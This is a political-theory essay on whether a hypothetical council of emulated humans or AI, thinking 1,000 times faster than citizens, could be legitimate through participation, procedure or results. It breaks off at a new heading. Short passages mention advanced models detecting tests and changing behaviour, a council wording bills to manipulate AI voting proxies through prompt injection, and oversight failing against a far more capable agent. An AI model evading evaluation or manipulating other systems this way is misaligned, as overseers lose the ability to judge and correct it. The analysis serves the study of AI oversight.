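# Input, throughput and output legitimacy for governing bodies too fast for citizens to follow

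## What legitimacy is, and three ways of being unable to follow a government

Political legitimacy is a governing body's right to make binding decisions, together with people's reasons to obey even the ones they dislike. Parliaments, courts and central banks all claim it. Political scientists group the grounds for legitimacy into three kinds: citizens take part in the decisions, the process is fair, and the results are good. Most governments rely on some mixture of these, and citizens who pay attention can check, at least roughly, whether they hold.

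Citizens could no longer follow their government by paying attention if it thought hundreds of times faster than they did. Emulated human minds or AI systems could form such a government if they held office. None exists, so claims about how one would behave rest on reasoning, while claims about how fast people read or how many words a parliament speaks rest on measurement. The question is which of the three grounds for legitimacy such a government could keep, and whether good results alone could justify rulers whom nobody can watch.

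### The right to rule and the belief in it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive concept of legitimacy from a normative one. In the best-known descriptive account, by the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe in it, whether from attachment to tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the legality of its rules. On that account, a regime that completely fools its subjects is as legitimate as one that deserves their trust. The normative concept concerns whether the subjects' belief is correct. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished effective authority, which gets people to act on its orders, from legitimate authority, which has the right to issue them.

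Legitimacy proper is a government's right to rule, while perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right. Surveys and experiments can measure only the belief. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that voters cannot verify their own influence even in ordinary elections, so legitimacy in the descriptive sense is a matter of belief and trust. Very fast officials would make the gap between belief and right more dangerous. They would have years of their own time to prepare for each evening's press conference, and might become extremely good at persuading citizens that they have the right to rule, whether or not they do.

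Legitimacy is also weaker than justice. John Rawls held that a legitimate government may be unjust, though a just one is always legitimate. Some philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin, allow that a government may have the right to issue a command that citizens have no obligation to obey. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf set a stricter standard. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he required any legitimating argument to establish a moral duty to obey binding decisions even when they conflict with a person's own preferences. His standard is more useful here because a government nobody can follow will eventually issue an order that looks wrong to the people who receive it, and they will want to know why they should comply.

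### Of, by, for and with the people

Scharpf found the grounds for such a duty in the Gettysburg Address, where Abraham Lincoln spoke of "government of the people, by the people, for the people". Government by the people has input legitimacy because its decisions come from the expressed preferences of the governed, so that in obeying the law they obey themselves. Government for the people has output legitimacy because its decisions serve the common interest, without abuse of power, by solving problems that people cannot solve alone, through markets or by voluntary cooperation. Scharpf attached conditions to both and thought neither was simple to meet.

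The terms "input" and "output" are older than their use for legitimacy. Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, traced them to the systems theory of David Easton, who in 1965 described citizens' demands and support as the input of a political system and government decisions as its output, but largely left out what happened in between. Schmidt addressed this gap by adding government "with" the people to Lincoln's government of, by and for the people. She called the corresponding ground throughput legitimacy, meaning that the process between preferences and decisions is competent, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

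Schmidt counted "of the people" as part of input legitimacy, while Scharpf considered it a precondition of everything else. He reasoned that government by or for a people requires a people with enough shared identity that a minority will accept being outvoted.

Engel and Scharpf also disagree about what sort of theory this is. Engel treats the distinction between input and output as descriptive and testable in a laboratory experiment. Scharpf offered input and output as arguments that justify the use of power. Both uses are workable, but they answer different questions. An experiment can show that people put up with a government because of its results, but not that those results give it a right to rule.

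### A council that lives 1,000 days in one

Suppose that a "fast council" of nine officials, either emulated humans or AI systems, lives through 1,000 days for each calendar day, while the "slow citizens" it governs live at ordinary speed. An emulated human, or "em", would be a computer model of one particular brain, accurate enough to have that person's habits of mind. More hardware would make the model think faster.

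The ratio comes from *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson worked out in detail what an economy of emulated workers, or "ems", might look like and took 1,000 times human speed as typical. Two pressures meet near that figure. Slower workers would see their jobs disappear before their careers ended, because the economy would double in size every few weeks, and faster workers would notice the signal delay when talking across a city. In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson put the common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 (250 to 4,000) and expected the first ems to run at about the speed of ordinary people. Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive while other AI was less than halfway to human ability, which progress in AI has since made hard to defend. The example does not depend on that assumption, since it needs only a round number with some reasoning behind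 it, and an AI council might run well above or below that speed.

At this ratio a calendar hour is about six weeks for the council, and a calendar day is 2.7 years. A four-year term is 4,000 years, longer than any emulated member could serve. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show podcast that ems would have to retire after roughly a subjective century, because their minds would become too fragile to compete with younger ones; in the book, the limit is a few centuries. One subjective century is 36 calendar days. If voters elected nine ems in January, all nine would probably have been replaced by early summer, and a single term would need somewhere between a dozen and forty generations of members.

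Now suppose that this council hides nothing. It publishes a complete transcript of its sessions in plain English. Members sit for a third of the time, which is eight hours in each of their days, and they speak one at a time at 150 words a minute. A calendar day then yields

1,000 days × 8 hours × 60 minutes × 150 words = 72,000,000 words.

A citizen who reads 250 words a minute would need 4,800 hours to read the record's 72 million words. Six hundred people, each reading eight hours a day, could cover it between them.

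Both rates are ordinary. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses the higher reading figure of 250 for college students. Across Brysbaert's range the council would need between 500 and about 860 readers, so the choice of rate matters little. Speed-reading does not help either. Brysbaert cites a review that found that people cannot read faster than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding, and even at that speed the day's transcript would take 1,200 hours.

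A state could easily afford 600 salaries, so the whole record could be read, but no single person would have read all of it. Each reader would cover about 13 of the 8,000 hours of debate. If each wrote a 400-word summary, the summaries for one calendar day would total 240,000 words and take 16 hours to read, by which time the council would have moved on by almost two years. At ordinary human speed, the same nine people would speak 72,000 words a day, which one reporter could read in under five hours. That reporter could keep up with a council running at up to about 1.7 times human speed.

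Nobody follows a whole government even now. *Speech in the British Hansard* (Alexander, 2023) puts the record of British parliamentary debates from 1803 to 2005 at 1.6 billion words, which would take well over a decade to read without stopping, and even that is not a verbatim record. The fast council would produce as many words in 22 calendar days. Citizens today manage by dividing the labour, with a housing reporter following housing and a patients' group following the health bill. But if the council's work were divided evenly into twenty subjects, each would still produce 3.6 million words a day, enough to occupy thirty full-time readers, so a specialist could not follow even one subject.

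The estimate of 72 million is low because it leaves out memoranda, private conversations and any work that members hand to assistants. In Hanson's scenario, ems do most of their work through "spurs", short-lived copies of themselves that finish a task and then end or retire. Each copy that contributed to a decision would add its own reasoning to the total.

### Volume, opacity and incomprehensibility

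A citizen could understand each step in the transcript, but there are too many steps and they come too quickly. Philosophers of science met this problem in computer simulation. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes how Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of "epistemic opacity" for simulations with more relevant computational steps than a human can follow. *Grounds for trust* (2019) suggests that someone might miss the steps of a justification because the process generates and discards them too fast for her to keep up.

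Opacity, in the narrower sense that applies to a government, means that the reasoning is hidden or that no tool yet exists to read it. The eighteenth-century House of Commons hid its reasoning. In 1722 it forbade printers to publish its debates, and publishers who defied the ban risked prison. Some magazines, as Alexander recounts, passed the debates off as news from Ancient Rome or from an invented country called Magna Lilliputia. Samuel Johnson, who had been in the gallery only once, later admitted to writing a famous speech attributed to William Pitt the Elder in his own garret. Any literate person could have understood the real debates and kept up with their volume, but people had no access to them. A neural network is also opaque if an engineer can print out every number in it but has no tool for working out what reasoning they encode, even if nobody is keeping a secret.

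Incomprehensibility is worse, because no human could follow the reasoning even with full access and unlimited time. For example, an AI council might close a port because some quantity it tracks has crossed a threshold. The quantity has no name in any language and combines more variables, tens of thousands of them, than anyone can hold in mind. Any paraphrase short enough to grasp leaves out whatever made the decision correct. It is uncertain whether real systems contain such quantities. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes Alvarado and Humphreys on machine representations whose features match no familiar concept. They wondered whether some of these are permanently unknowable, but did not show that any are.

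Two thought experiments separate the cases. Unlimited time would remove the problem of volume for a citizen, and full access with perfect instruments would remove the problem of opacity. If she had all of these and still could not follow, the reasoning would be incomprehensible to her. Humphreys's strict category, essential opacity, covers processes that an agent cannot know, but *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) notes that "cannot" is practical here and depends on the agent's limited time, money and computing power. The category would therefore include both a transcript that is too long and a concept that is too strange. Grouping them together may do little harm for simulations, but it matters a good deal for a government, because more readers or a slower council would solve the problem of volume and do nothing for incomprehensibility.

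In practice, citizens have trouble telling opacity from incomprehensibility. Until someone builds the missing instrument, they cannot tell whether a machine that nobody has read could be read.

The philosopher John Danaher, whose work is the usual starting point on this subject, uses the words differently. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher worries about systems in which algorithms structure and constrain how people can take part in public decisions. The paper defines "opacity" as "potential incomprehensibility to human reasoning", which is incomprehensibility in the sense above. Its contrasting term, "hiddenness", refers to the covert collection and use of people's data, not to secret reasoning. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), Danaher admitted to having conflated three kinds of opacity that Jenna Burrell had distinguished: deliberate concealment, the audience's lack of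 technical training, and a mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world. Burrell's article, *How the machine thinks*, attributes this mismatch to scale as well as to the characteristics of machine learning algorithms, so it partly involves volume as well as incomprehensibility.

Citizens may be unable to follow a council of emulated humans simply because it says too much. Hanson's ems keep the mental habits of the people they copy, and nobody can usefully reorganise their brains beyond a limited set of tweaks, so a person could follow any argument that persuades one of them. The members could meet behind closed doors, although a law could forbid it. Hanson also thinks that ems might read the surface of one another's minds, in which case some of their deliberation would never become speech. Their language would probably drift too, because they would talk among themselves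 for a thousand subjective years in each calendar year, and English from a thousand years ago is a foreign language to modern readers. But a patient citizen could learn the new language, so the drift would only add to the time she needs.

Citizens may be unable to follow a superhuman AI council in all three ways at once. It could produce more text than anyone can read, reach its decisions in a form that no instrument can decode, and rely on concepts that no human mind can hold. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that governors and governed have roughly similar cognitive architectures. Independent bodies such as central banks strain that assumption within limits, and a superintelligent governor would break it. The emulated council is an awkward case for this argument, because its members have the same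 architecture as the people they govern and still nobody can keep up with them. Governors therefore need to be comparable to citizens in speed as well as in architecture.

### Two publics

There is good reason to want officials this fast, because a government would also have to rule minds that run much faster than humans, as most ems do in Hanson's scenario. Fast subjects are emulated or AI minds that run near the council's speed and live under the same decisions. If a parliament spent one calendar year on a bill, they would experience a wait of 1,000 years. If a judge adjourned at five in the afternoon until nine the next morning, they would experience a wait of nearly two years. Frauds and emergencies among fast subjects would begin and end between two sittings of any human institution, so only officials near their speed could respond in time.

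Fast subjects could also follow the council. *Solving the Black Box Problem* stresses that opacity is relative to an agent, and the same holds for volume. A fast subject would face 72,000 words of transcript per day of its own life. That is about five hours of reading, which one determined reader could manage and a small newspaper could manage easily. The same published record would therefore keep fast subjects reasonably well informed while leaving slower ones hopelessly behind.

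This brings back the preposition that Scharpf set aside as a precondition. He argues that majority rule needs a shared "we", so that the losers of a vote can trust the winners to care about their welfare. Slow citizens and fast subjects probably would not have one. A quarrel that slow citizens remember from last month would be about eighty years old for the ems, and most of the ems who took part would be close to retirement.

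## Input legitimacy: what voters can still decide

Input legitimacy, as Scharpf defined it, requires binding decisions to come from "the authentic expression of the preferences" of the constituency. It gives citizens a reason to comply only under certain conditions, and a council that works a thousand times faster than its voters makes all of those conditions harder to meet.

Voters' preferences have to be informed. Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats*, held that missing information, lazy thinking, disorienting media and demagogues distort what people say they want, so a government gains little legitimacy by simply carrying out raw opinion. He wanted voters to have what the political theorist Robert Dahl called an "enlightened understanding" of where a preferred policy would lead. The majority also has to care about the minority, which is why Scharpf required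 a shared identity. If 51 of every 100 voters put every burden on the other 49, those 49 have no reason to accept the result, even if the count was fair.

Citizens of an ordinary democracy participate in several ways that they seldom need to tell apart. They choose officials, instruct them, consent to the arrangement under which officials rule, and influence individual decisions. A speed gap damages some of these forms of participation much more than others.

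### Choosing and instructing the council

Suppose the fast council passes one act per day of its own time. It would then pass 1,000 acts each calendar day and about 1.46 million between elections four years apart. A voter who spent one minute on each act would need 16 hours and 40 minutes every day.

Citizens can still vote, but a vote conveys very little information. Picking one of eight candidates conveys as much as answering three yes-or-no questions. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay on how settlers might design a government from scratch, treats the ballot as a bottleneck for this reason. Voters cannot use a ballot to explain their choice or say what they would give up to get something else.

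An election could send a misleading signal even if every voter had read the whole record. Suppose a council has passed three acts. Groups A, B and C each make up 20 per cent of the electorate, and each dislikes a different act and likes the other two. Group D, the remaining 40 per cent, dislikes all three. A, B and C like most of the record, so they re-elect the council with 60 per cent of the vote, even though D and one other group form a 60 per cent majority against each act. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. It can arise in any election in which voters judge several policies at once. An opposition can campaign on one unpopular act out of three, but out of 1.46 million it could campaign on only a few dozen, and voters would judge the rest without having seen them.

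Scharpf described a milder case. As European governments lost control over their economies, he expected voters to decide elections on candidates' personalities and scandals, or on outcomes such as unemployment, inflation and even floods, whether or not the government had caused them. Citizens who cannot follow a fast council would judge it in much the same way. They could vote on whether life had got better or worse, but that is a judgement about output.

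Voters could still dismiss their rulers, but if those rulers are emulated humans, voters would barely choose them. Officials who retired after a subjective century would be gone 36 days into a four-year term, and someone else would pick their successors. To elect every generation, voters would have to vote every five weeks. A four-week campaign would last 77 years for candidates running at full speed, long enough for them to forget why they had made a promise. AI officials need not retire, though thousands of subjective years of learning might change them as much as replacing them would.

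Voters' instructions become outdated even faster than officials do. If citizens need six months to collect signatures, argue and hold a referendum, their answer reaches the council 500 subjective years after the question came up. Some politicians have tried to shorten this delay. *Synthetic political actors*, a study of ten AI-driven candidates and parties, includes AI Steve, whose makers promised to tie him continuously to constituents' feedback, and Takahiro Anno, who used AI in a Japanese campaign to gather voters' concerns on a large scale. Such tools collect opinions faster, but they don't help people form them any faster.

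Instructions would therefore have to be broad, such as "halve child poverty" or "evict nobody without a hearing", to stay valid for centuries of the council's time. Citizens could give such instructions with the reflection Scharpf asks for, because they would not need to master policy detail. But the council would decide, more than a million times, what the words meant.

### Consenting to the arrangement

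Consent is the form of input least affected by the council's speed, because citizens can give it at their own pace. Before the council exists, they could spend two years arguing over whether to have one, how fast it should run and what should be outside its authority, and then hold a referendum. Scharpf traced the force of consent to a maxim of Roman law, *volenti non fit iniuria*, meaning that someone who has agreed to a thing cannot complain that it wrongs her. Citizens would be agreeing to a short list of rules, which they could understand even if they never understood why the council closed a port.

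*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues against replacing voting with AI summaries of what the population wants, partly because the rules for transferring power must be evident to everyone, and everyone must know that they are. Rules for a fast council could meet this demanding standard for consent.

A referendum, though, gives only the consent of those who vote yes. If it passes by 60 to 40, the Roman maxim doesn't cover the 40 percent who voted no, and they must rely on the goodwill of the majority. Consent also weakens over time. Ten calendar days after the vote, the council has been through 27 more years of its own time, and its members may have reinterpreted every rule on the list. In Scharpf's account of Europe, national governments and parliaments decided explicitly, after open political argument, to make the European Central Bank independent,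 whereas the European Court of Justice expanded its authority with much less political attention. The Court took decades to do this, and a fast council could live through as many years in a fortnight. Citizens would have to be able to withdraw their consent, so it is very important to the design that consent lapses unless they renew it.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* raises the worry that once people believe a ruler's judgement is superhuman, nobody will feel qualified to overrule it, and conditional authorisation will become unconditional. This worry applies fully to a superhuman AI council, but less to nine emulated humans, because voters would know they were ordinary people with a great deal of time.

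### Influencing single decisions

If the council debated a bill for a year of its own time, the bill would be introduced at nine in the morning and become law before six that evening. A citizen who heard about it at lunch and wrote a letter after supper would be writing about a law already passed. She could influence only the decisions the council held open for her. If the public could take up one act a week, it would deal with 209 in a term, or about one in every 7,000 acts.

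Scharpf gives a way to pick them, arguing that a measure needs more legitimacy the more harm it does. Rules on which everyone's interests coincide, such as which side of the road to drive on, need the least. Rules that everyone wants in some form but that divide the gains unequally, as between landlords and tenants, need more. Measures by which one group gains only at another's expense, including benefits paid out of general taxation and conscription limited to young men, need the most. Citizens too slow to follow every decision could reserve this last class for themselves and leave technical standards to the council.

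However, somebody would have to sort a thousand acts a day into these classes, and only the council or its staff could keep up. Small acts also add up. A new charge of a penny a month is trivial, but a council that added a thousand such charges a day would raise a household's bills by £10 a month after one day and by £3,650 a month after a year.

### Software that votes at the council's speed

The usual proposal for closing the gap is to give each citizen an automated system that can vote quickly for them. In *Reimagining Democracy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked, as a question for debate, how people would feel about a device that inferred their preferences from their actions and voted for them "thousands of times per day". If a council passed 1,000 acts a day, citizens would need to vote at nearly that rate to decide on each one.

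The researcher César Hidalgo proposed a related idea, "augmented democracy", in 2018. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) explains that parties offer voters bundles of policies because nobody has time to judge every proposal separately. Software that knew a citizen's views could judge them for her, so the bundle would no longer be necessary. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from a book on AI and democracy, extends this to a legislature of millions of proxies that debate and vote on laws. Each proxy would consult its owner only when her past behaviour did not make her position clear.

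This idea is attractive mainly because the proxies could keep up with the governing body. Citizens would also have continuous and detailed influence. People who rarely vote would count as much as people who always do, and a minority that never wins a district would be represented in every vote. Each act would need its own majority, so Ostrogorski's paradox would disappear.

Their accuracy is so far moderate. Gudiño-Rosero used data from 267 volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on half of the volunteers correctly predicted 69 to 77 per cent of the other half's choices from little more than each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. This was mostly more accurate than assuming that people want whatever their own side's candidate proposes. The predictions were better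 for liberals than for conservatives, and for graduates than for everyone else. The models were several generations older than today's.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested newer AI models on the reported votes of nearly 11,000 Americans in three presidential elections. The models matched the votes of about 85 per cent of individuals. A proxy that cast 1,000 votes a day with the same accuracy would go against its owner's wishes about 150 times a day.

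Qi and colleagues found that such mistakes do not fall evenly. If they did, a true majority of 55 per cent would show up as 53.5 per cent and still win. Instead, the predicted vote share of a demographic group could be wrong by 10 points or more even when individual accuracy looked good. A 10-point error in a group that makes up a fifth of the electorate moves the total by two points, enough to decide a close vote. Asking the model repeatedly did not help, because it made the same mistake every time, and telling it to be fair could double a group's error.

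Users could in principle correct the AI agents that represent them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they would, using a public website. An AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes on her views and joins discussions while she is away, and she can edit anything it has written for her. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, eight ever revised one. Opinions that agents wrote unsupervised also resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic, and in one discussion 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

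Little was at stake on the site, and Low and Duys suspect in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people do not bother to check an agent when the outcome changes nothing. Binding votes would probably draw more corrections, but they would also require far more. Every week the site emails each user about the action most likely to have misrepresented them, and under a fast council that would be one action for every 7,000 votes.

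A citizen who checked ten of her proxy's votes a week, chosen at random, would know within a year, to about three percentage points, how often it voted as she would have. But she could check only votes on which she had a view, and she would rely on the proxy or the council to tell her what each act did. The council would also write the bills that the proxies read, which matters because a text can be worded to change how a language model behaves. Gudiño-Rosero also simulated such attacks, known as prompt injection, on AI-run deliberation. A council with 1,000 days to draft each calendar day's bills would have ample time to learn which wording changes how proxies vote.

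Even if the software never errs, predicting a citizen's vote is not the same as asking her. A surgeon with a perfect forecast that a patient would agree to an operation still does not have her consent, and he has to ask if she is awake. The difference hardly matters when a law matches a citizen's wishes, since Scharpf thought that such a law needs no justification to her. It matters when she is outvoted, because the winners of an ordinary vote can tell her that she took part, while the winners of a proxy vote can tell her only that a program predicted her opinion correctly.

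Defenders can reply that delegation is old and that knowingly appointing a proxy is itself an act of will. Shareholders already let others vote for them, and Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* reports that JPMorgan is moving to an AI system for votes on $7 trillion of clients' assets. This reply is sound, but the proxy is then one more official whom the citizen has chosen and cannot follow. Low and Duys accept that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for her. They add that an agent whose owner never returns to correct it ends up reflecting the company that built its underlying model.

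Proxies also have a limit that better engineering would not remove. A slow citizen has no opinion to predict on most of the council's thousand daily acts. A proxy could only work out what she would think if she had studied the question, and the most faithful way to do that would be to run a copy of her at the council's speed and let it study. After one calendar month, that copy would have lived 83 years that she had not, so it would be a fast subject with her childhood memories and its vote would no longer be hers.

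The case for using the same software as an adviser is much stronger. Out of each day's thousand acts, it could show its owner the one she would most object to. Citizens who can't follow every act would then have their own way to choose which acts the council should hold open, and they would still cast their own votes.

### Two constituencies, one ballot

Fast subjects would need none of this. They would experience the council as passing one act a day, and an election every 35 hours of ordinary time would be one every four years of their lives. They could read the debates, write to members, organise against a bill and remember at the polls who voted for it. The same nine officials, passing the same laws, could have as much input legitimacy for fast subjects as any present-day parliament has for its voters, and very little for slow citizens.

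Giving everyone one vote does not settle how often to hold elections. If they are held every four calendar years, a fast subject who works for a subjective century has a one in forty chance of an election during her career. Holding them every 35 hours, which is about four years for a fast subject, would require slow citizens to vote 250 times a year, and most would soon stop. It is also unclear whether votes should be equal per person or per year lived under the council's laws. The two differ by a factor of 1,000, because in one calendar year a slow citizen lives one year under those laws and a fast subject lives a thousand.

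Fast subjects could also come to outnumber slow citizens, because emulated and AI minds can be copied. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, their population might double monthly. One million fast subjects would then outnumber ten million slow citizens within four months, and permanently. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler, whom Scharpf quotes, imagined Germany annexing Denmark and promising the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would have equal votes, but they would still be right to feel that they no longer governed themselves. Weiler's point was that a majority may bind a minority only within a single people. Slow citizens would be in the Danes' position, unless the constitution guaranteed them a majority of seats, in which case fast subjects would be in that position.

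The two groups might become one people. Scharpf found no single factor that creates a shared identity. Divisions of language and religion seem to undermine majority rule in Canada and Belgium, but similar divisions in Switzerland do not. The first emulated people would also remember human lives and have slow relatives. But a generation of them passes in about nine calendar days, so that memory would have to survive thousands of generations within a slow citizen's lifetime.

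Separate governments would let each group rule itself only as long as neither group's decisions affected the other. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for them. The European Union handles such spillovers by seeking broad agreement among governments, which often leads to deadlock. If each constituency in a joint council could veto measures that seriously hurt it, a month's hesitation by slow citizens would mean an 83-year wait for fast subjects.

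Input legitimacy would therefore cover the council itself but almost none of its laws. Slow citizens could consent to the council, dismiss it and set its broad aims, but they would make hardly any of its individual decisions. Someone who appoints a trustee is in a similar position, and has good reason to accept the trustee's routine decisions. That reason probably extends to road markings and technical standards, but it does not extend to conscription or a ruinous tax. For those, the council would have to wait for the slow citizens to decide or justify itself on other grounds.

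## Throughput legitimacy: fair procedure at a speed nobody can watch

Fair procedure might supply those grounds, because it can bind people who had no vote on the outcome. A losing party has reason to accept a judge's ruling if the judge heard both sides, applied the law and gave reasons. A fast council could try to govern slow citizens on the same terms.

Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, defines the five components of good procedure. Efficacy means officials make and carry out decisions competently and without waste. Accountability means they explain their actions to somebody who can hold them responsible. Transparency means the public can find out what they decided and how. Openness means they will deal with any group that wants a say in a policy, and inclusiveness means they involve those groups evenly, so that no interest dominates.

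Fairness underlies all five. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, describe it as applying the rules equally and appropriately to everyone, in a way that "can be seen to be fair". A single hearing in an open courtroom is both fair and visibly so. A council running at a thousand times human speed might treat like cases alike for centuries of its own time, but its slower citizens would have no easy way to tell it from a council that merely kept tidy records.

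### What the council could keep

Efficacy would be the easiest component of throughput legitimacy to keep. Schmidt uses "efficacy" for how well officials do their job and "effectiveness" for whether the policy works, and either can exist without the other. A council that drafted, costed and passed a pension reform in a morning would have shown only that it works quickly. Speed can also weaken the other components. The EU's institutions used early agreements, reached in meetings called trilogues, for 28 per cent of their jointly decided laws in 1999–2004 and 80 per cent in 2004–2009. According to Schmidt, these agreements cut parliamentary debate short and excluded the views of smaller parties.

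The council could also be more open than any human government. Caputo recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that the US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments. Agencies with that many comments sort them and attend first to the commenters most likely to sue. If the council's nine members divided the comments among themselves and spent five minutes on each, working eight hours a day, they could finish in 810 of their own days, which is less than 20 hours of calendar time.

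A citizen who received a thoughtful personal reply the next morning still could not tell whether her comment had changed anything. *The Dilemmas of Pursuing 'Throughput Legitimacy' through Participatory Mechanisms* compares two schemes through which technocratic bodies consulted civil society, one "window dressing" and the other close to best practice, and finds that both relied on backstage negotiation to keep participants on board. Window dressing takes a human agency some effort, but the council could easily write 700,000 well-argued replies while ignoring every comment.

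Inclusiveness would be harder, because fast groups would be best placed to take part in open consultations. In the three hours a slow citizen spends writing a letter, a trade association of fast subjects has 125 days of its own time to commission a study, brief its members and prepare answers to her objections. Schmidt lists unequal access and capture by special interests among the common problems of consultation, and notes that the European Commission has sometimes brought in under-represented groups, such as women and consumers, itself. A fast council would have to go much further and reserve a share of its attention for slow groups, or pay fast advocates to speak for them. Those advocates would have the same drawback as voting proxies, since their clients could not follow what they did.

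Schmidt observes that the European Commission, which works at ordinary speed, has put so many documents online that information overload has made it less transparent. Publication would also favour one of the council's two publics over the other. The European Stability Mechanism, which lends to eurozone states in trouble, keeps the reasons for its investment decisions private on the argument that the markets would gain most from them. The council's fast subjects would be the quickest traders. If the council published the route of a new railway at nine in the morning, they would have 41 days of their own time to buy up the land before ten. Letting slow citizens read the plan a day early would offset this advantage, but fast subjects would then wait what is for them 2.7 years to see their own government's plan.

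A duty to record everything can also push discussion off the record. Schmidt notes that when EU rules required more public debate, negotiations often moved to lunches and corridors. Nine officials who could meet informally a thousand times a day would have many more chances to negotiate this way.

### Little credit for good procedure, heavy blame for bad

Schmidt argues that even if the council did well on all five components, it would gain less legitimacy than one might hope. More participation or better results usually make a government look more legitimate, and a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Better procedure hardly registers with the public and cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure damages the legitimacy gained from both.

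Schmidt's main example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 after charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. One commissioner had signed a large contract for her dentist to do HIV research. The scandal obscured the Commission's successful negotiations over the euro and enlargement, and it strengthened the case of critics who already thought the EU undemocratic. Schmidt argues that the Watergate cover-up likewise did more harm than the burglary and cast doubt on Richard Nixon's whole record, including the opening to China.

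These are illustrations, and Schmidt does not compare them with governments that behaved as badly and suffered little for it. Caputo holds that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they understand the reasons for it. If so, good procedure does win some acceptance. Both may be right, since a clear letter can help a woman accept losing her disability claim without changing her view of the government that sent it.

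If Schmidt is right, scandals are a particular problem for a fast council, because the same rate of corruption would look very different to slow citizens and fast subjects. Suppose one act in 100,000 is corrupt, which would be a very good record for any government. Slow citizens would face a new scandal about every 100 days and would probably conclude that the council was rotten. Fast subjects would live through about 270 years between scandals, and most of them would never see one.

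The political scientist Jens Steffek doubts that procedure deserves its own category. In *The limits of proceduralism* (2019), he argues that throughput legitimacy has "fuzzy borders" and can easily be used to defend the unelected expert bodies it is supposed to judge, because its standards suit them. The complaint about borders is fair. Schmidt counts accountability as throughput, while the political scientist Giandomenico Majone put it under output, and Schmidt concedes that interest groups' testimony can be hard to assign to input or throughput. Schmidt and Wood report that Steffek also wonders whether popular anger at the EU is about procedure. People are angry about migration, economic stagnation, national identity and fair shares, and he sees little hope of answering them by fine-tuning procedures.

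Schmidt and Wood reply that this asks too much of throughput, which was only meant to complement good results and adequate participation. They add that its criteria can be used for criticism. Sandra Kröger applied them to interest groups at EU level and found that anti-poverty and environmental groups in particular were somewhat remote from the people they claimed to represent. David Coen and Alexander Katsaitis applied them to hearings in the European Parliament and found that think tanks were by far the most common participants.

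The reply saves the concept but does little to legitimize the council. In the EU, national elections provide some input for procedure to complement, whereas slow citizens would have almost no input on individual laws. Steffek's worry about apology also applies fully, because the council would have unlimited time to satisfy every criterion on paper. Citizens could therefore use a failure on any of the five components as a reason to object, but passing them would not give the council a right to rule.

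### Why the parts of accountability can fail together

Citizens depend on accountability to discover whether the other four components exist in practice. In the standard analysis, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, officials are accountable when they give information about their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, have to debate that conduct with the forum, and may face consequences. Schmidt and Wood stress that information alone is not enough, because officials can publish an account and people can discuss it without anything happening.

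Rost argues that in ordinary institutions information, debate and consequences back each other up. A central bank can be obscure about its reasoning but still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its governors. As a hypothetical example, if each of the three fails to stop one abuse in ten, and the failures are independent, only one abuse in a thousand gets past them all.

Rost claims that this independence disappears when the governing agent far exceeds its overseers. Published reasoning helps only a forum that can interpret it, a hearing helps only if the forum can tell a good answer from a bad one, and a penalty deters only if it falls on the right conduct. All three depend on the forum's ability to judge the agent, so without that ability they fail on the same cases. In the invented example, one abuse in ten then gets through instead of one in a thousand.

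The evidence from existing institutions is suggestive but thin. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI. The US Food and Drug Administration did well on all of Bovens's parts because its reviewers can still assess the mostly narrow AI systems in medical devices. American courts that use secret commercial software to predict reoffending did worse, but the software is simple and forced disclosure would fix most of the problem. Disclosure stops working with the most advanced models, which can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's. The most capable systems in the sample were also subject to the weakest rules, their developers' voluntary commitments, so the comparison cannot show whether the systems' capability or the weak rules caused the trouble.

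The claim is probably too strong about consequences. Rost considers them the most tractable part, and voters can dismiss a council they do not understand. But if dismissal does not depend on conduct, it gives members no reason to behave well.

An emulated council would fail differently. A human forum could understand any one of its acts, so the forum could still get information about each act it had time to examine, and debate it. Consequences would usually come too late. If an inquiry takes four weeks, the council will have lived through 77 years by the time the inquiry reports. If each member serves a full subjective century and their careers are evenly staggered, only about two of the nine officials who passed the act would still be in office to answer for it.

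### Reading a sample

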